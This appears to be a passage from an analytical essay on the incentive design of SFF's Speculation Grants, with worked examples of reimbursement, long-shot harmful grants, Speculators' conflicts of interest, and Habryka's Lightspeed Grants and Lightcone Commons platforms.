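In 2025, SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, had $80,000 in Speculation Grants and a recommendation of $1.5 million. SFF deducted the $80,000, so SecureDNA's total was the same as if the round had paid for everything. The Speculators got some of the money to SecureDNA several months earlier and guaranteed it a place in the round, though a $10,000 grant would also have guaranteed the place. Yet the first $80,000 for such a popular organisation probably counted as very valuable at settlement.

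Suppose a Speculator has $50,000 and the settlement normalizer turns out to be 2. The panel is certain to value a well-known favourite at 90 cents per dollar, so granting it the $50,000 would return $90,000 to the Speculator's budget, a gain of $40,000. An unknown group has a 30% chance of the same valuation and a 70% chance of being judged worthless, so the same grant would return $27,000 on average, a loss of $23,000. But the favourite would have received its money anyway, while the unknown group might have had no other way into the round.

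Backing favourites can be useful, because even a popular organisation may need to pay salaries before the round ends. Without reimbursement, a small funder who expects a larger one to pay for a project has reason to hold back. If several funders think this way, a project they all like can wait months for its first funding. Returning the $50,000 removes that reason to wait. The case for giving the Speculator another $40,000 seems weaker, since nearly anyone could have made the same choice.

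### Long shots that may do harm

The commenter who asked whether a grant's value could go below zero had co-written a post on how impact markets can encourage risky and harmful projects. The commenter imagined a project with a 10% chance of impressing the panel more than all the other Speculation Grants combined. The project might also cause a terrible accident, so on balance it would be better not to fund it. If the worst possible valuation is zero, a Speculator who wants a larger budget may fund it anyway.

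Suppose, for example, that Dinah grants the project $50,000, other Speculators have granted $950,000 in total, and Tallinn returns a fixed $1 million. If the gamble succeeds, the panel considers each of Dinah's dollars a hundred times as valuable as anyone else's. If the others' dollars count as one cent each, their grants are worth $9,500 in total and hers is worth $50,000, so she gets about $840,000 of the $1 million. If the gamble fails, she gets nothing. Her average return is $84,000, compared with $50,000 for an ordinary grant of the same size.

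The gamble pays only because the settlement budget is fixed. If Tallinn instead returned three times the summed first-dollar value, Dinah could get back at most $150,000. She would then get back $15,000 on average, for an average loss of $35,000. A penalty for harmful grants would also help. With the fixed budget, taking a further $38,000 from her whenever the gamble failed would cancel her expected gain.

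The commenter also thought that such a reward would worsen the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can take an action alone, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic of them is convinced. If each of 40 Speculators independently had a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one would fund it would be 87%, compared with 64% for the original 20 Speculators. A Speculator who sees that 39 colleagues have passed on a project should normally take this as a warning. But if the settlement budget is fixed, a Speculator who funds the project alone wouldn't have to share the reward.

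The danger is probably smaller in practice than the example suggests. The panel usually judges a grant within a year, when much of the risk still lies ahead, so it can consider the chance of an accident. Dinah wins only if the panel overlooks that risk or the project succeeds very quickly. A market that paid out years later, once the outcome was known, would reward lucky gamblers more reliably.

Dinah also gains nothing personally. SFF could change how it settles her grant or refuse to make it, as Habryka says it did with advocacy organisations. But an organisation can't fully rely on a Speculator's promise if SFF may overrule it, so this protection makes the program less useful to the people it is meant to help.

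### A budget spent on mathematics camps

The incentives work only on Speculators who want a larger budget. Aaronson seems to have spent his 2022 budget on projects that the round's evaluators were unlikely to value, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund allows. When he asked readers for suggestions, he said the other Speculators already covered AI risk well, so he would leave it to them. He received more than twenty pitches and gave the whole $200,000 to pre-university math and science education.

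*Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant WINNERS!* lists nine grants. The largest was $57,000 for Canada/USA Mathcamp, a summer program Aaronson had attended at 15, mainly to pay for COVID testing so that it could meet in person again. A mathematics circle in Oregon that had just lost its funding got $30,000, enough for another year. Others went to a state school in rural Maine, a coding program in Ethiopia that was expanding to Jamaica, and one-to-one coaching for British children who struggle with numbers.

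Aaronson accepted that climate change and pandemics were more important. But he knew this field well enough to tell good programs from bad ones, and $10,000 could be a windfall for a program. He also considered that each recipient had to complete SFF's application, which a small mathematics program would do for $20,000 but a large global health charity might not.

Tallinn's published priorities at the time listed education among the causes he was unlikely to fund, so a panel working for him may well have given these grants a low value. SFF has not published how the grants were settled. If their first-dollar value was zero, Aaronson would have had no budget left for more grants unless Tallinn added money. He doesn't seem to have minded that prospect, since he wrote that on his deathbed he might be at least as happy about these grants as about any of his research.

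The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists eight of the nine grants, worth $190,000, among its early Speculation Grants. The exception is $10,000 for Powderhouse, a new school in Massachusetts. So SFF honoured choices that had little to do with its usual causes. But a Speculator with unusual tastes may be able to make such grants only once, while one who agrees with the panel can continue for years. Over time, control of the money should therefore shift towards Speculators who think like the panel, including on questions where the panel is wrong.

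### Speculators with organisations of their own

One reader suggested to Aaronson that donors might avoid giving to friends or to places they came from. Aaronson replied that such ties are often how a donor knows a program is good. He had given 43.5% of the money to programs he already knew and the rest to ones he had never heard of, and he disclosed his connections to readers.

Many Speculators have closer ties than that, because SFF recruits people who work in the fields it funds. Several on the public list of February 2025 lead organisations that received money that year:

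| Organisation | Speculator on the public list | Speculation Grants in 2025 | Total recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Nate Soares, president | $215,000 | $1,607,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Oliver Habryka, chief executive | $150,000 | $1,311,000 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | Deger Turan, chief executive | $65,000 | $750,000 |

SFF's early list also includes $100,000 for the research group of Roman Yampolskiy, who was on the 2025 list too. Other Speculators could easily have chosen these well-known groups, so none of this suggests that any of these people approved a grant to their own organisation. Soares and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were Recommenders on the main track in 2025, but that track provided only $46,000 of the institute's $1.6 million.

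Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest at the start of a round, and the panel votes on whether each person should step aside. Anyone who steps aside may answer questions about the organisation but can't direct money to it. Neither SFF's description of the Speculation Grants program nor its published rules for 2026 contain a similar procedure for Speculators, though the separate instructions SFF gives them may include one.

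Such a rule would matter because a grant to a Speculator's own employer is the most obvious way a spreadsheet budget could end up paying that Speculator's salary. Other funders have published their approaches. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, expected many grants to go to people the fund's members already knew. It would have allowed most of these if the relevant connections were disclosed. Open Philanthropy's policy covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones. SFF would find public disclosure difficult while more than half of its Speculators are anonymous, but it could still require Speculators to tell SFF and one another about their conflicts.

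### Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

Habryka has tried twice to improve on SFF's design. Lightspeed Grants, the 2023 round in which SFF's Speculators could spend their existing balances, offered applicants an answer within 14 days if they asked for one. Over 200 applicants chose to be considered for both a quick grant and the full round. About three weeks after applications closed, the organisers told them that quick grants had ended and that any further money would come from the full round.

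The round distributed about $10 million, twice the original plan, but Lightcone Infrastructure has not repeated it. Habryka later explained that the round had taken around eight months of staff time, plus $20,000 for each of the five evaluators. He thought continuing would cost about $500,000 a year, and money for running costs was hard to find. A Speculator can approve a grant in a week, but the slow evaluation afterwards still needs funding.

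In *Lightcone Commons* (July 2026), Habryka announced a permanent platform that any large donor could join, with a round every three months. He expected about $20 million for the first round, including $10 million from Tallinn if other funders gave as much. He had told Chen that SFF's block on advocacy grants "pushed me over the edge". The new platform therefore gives nobody a veto over what others fund, although Lightcone may decline to handle a particular payment.

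Lightcone Commons calls its equivalent of Speculators direct grantors. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates money to that project, the first $10,000 of the allocation goes back to the grantor's budget. If the round allocates only $4,000, the grantor presumably gets back $4,000. Habryka encourages funders to enlarge the budgets of grantors who chose well and to repay part of a grant that narrowly missed selection, but no formula requires them to do either.

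This makes Dinah's gamble pointless, at least by default. She could get back no more than her $50,000, and with a 10% chance of success her average return would be at most $5,000. Backing a safe favourite would no longer enlarge her budget either, but it would still be the surest way to avoid losing money. A bold success would bring no automatic gain to offset the failures. A grantor who spent the whole budget each round and recovered 80% of it would go from $100,000 to about $51,000 in three rounds. Funders will have to notice the grantors who take worthwhile risks and top up their budgets, which SFF's formula was meant to do for Tallinn.

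Lightcone Commons also considers applications that no grantor has supported. Habryka had complained to Chen that SFF asks applicants why they need money quickly even when they don't. His announcement at first said that SFF required a Speculation Grant for every application. After a commenter familiar with SFF's rounds pointed out that Recommenders can whitelist applications without one, Habryka changed it to say that applicants need a Speculation Grant to be considered "on the same basis as other applicants". He added that he still wouldn't feel comfortable telling anyone that the grant was meaningfully optional. SFF's own figure of over 95% suggests that his caution is sensible.

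Without that filter, someone else has to screen the weaker applications. Lightcone's staff read each one and rate it from one to five stars, but evaluators can ignore the ratings and need not read every application. Mowshowitz planned to skip projects outside his main interests. This should save time, but it may mean that no evaluator looks closely at a project in an unfashionable field.

Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky, Soares and Habryka, who are all on SFF's public list of Speculators, were also confirmed as evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Evaluators there receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so someone who directs $2 million earns $40,000. Lightspeed's evaluators got the same fee however much they directed. The percentage fee rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust, but it also gives them a personal reason to want to direct more money.

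Recommendations from the first round were due around 23 October 2026, but no results seem to be public. The results might provide little evidence about reimbursement, because Habryka expected direct grants to be limited in that round. He hoped that in later rounds most successful applicants would receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.
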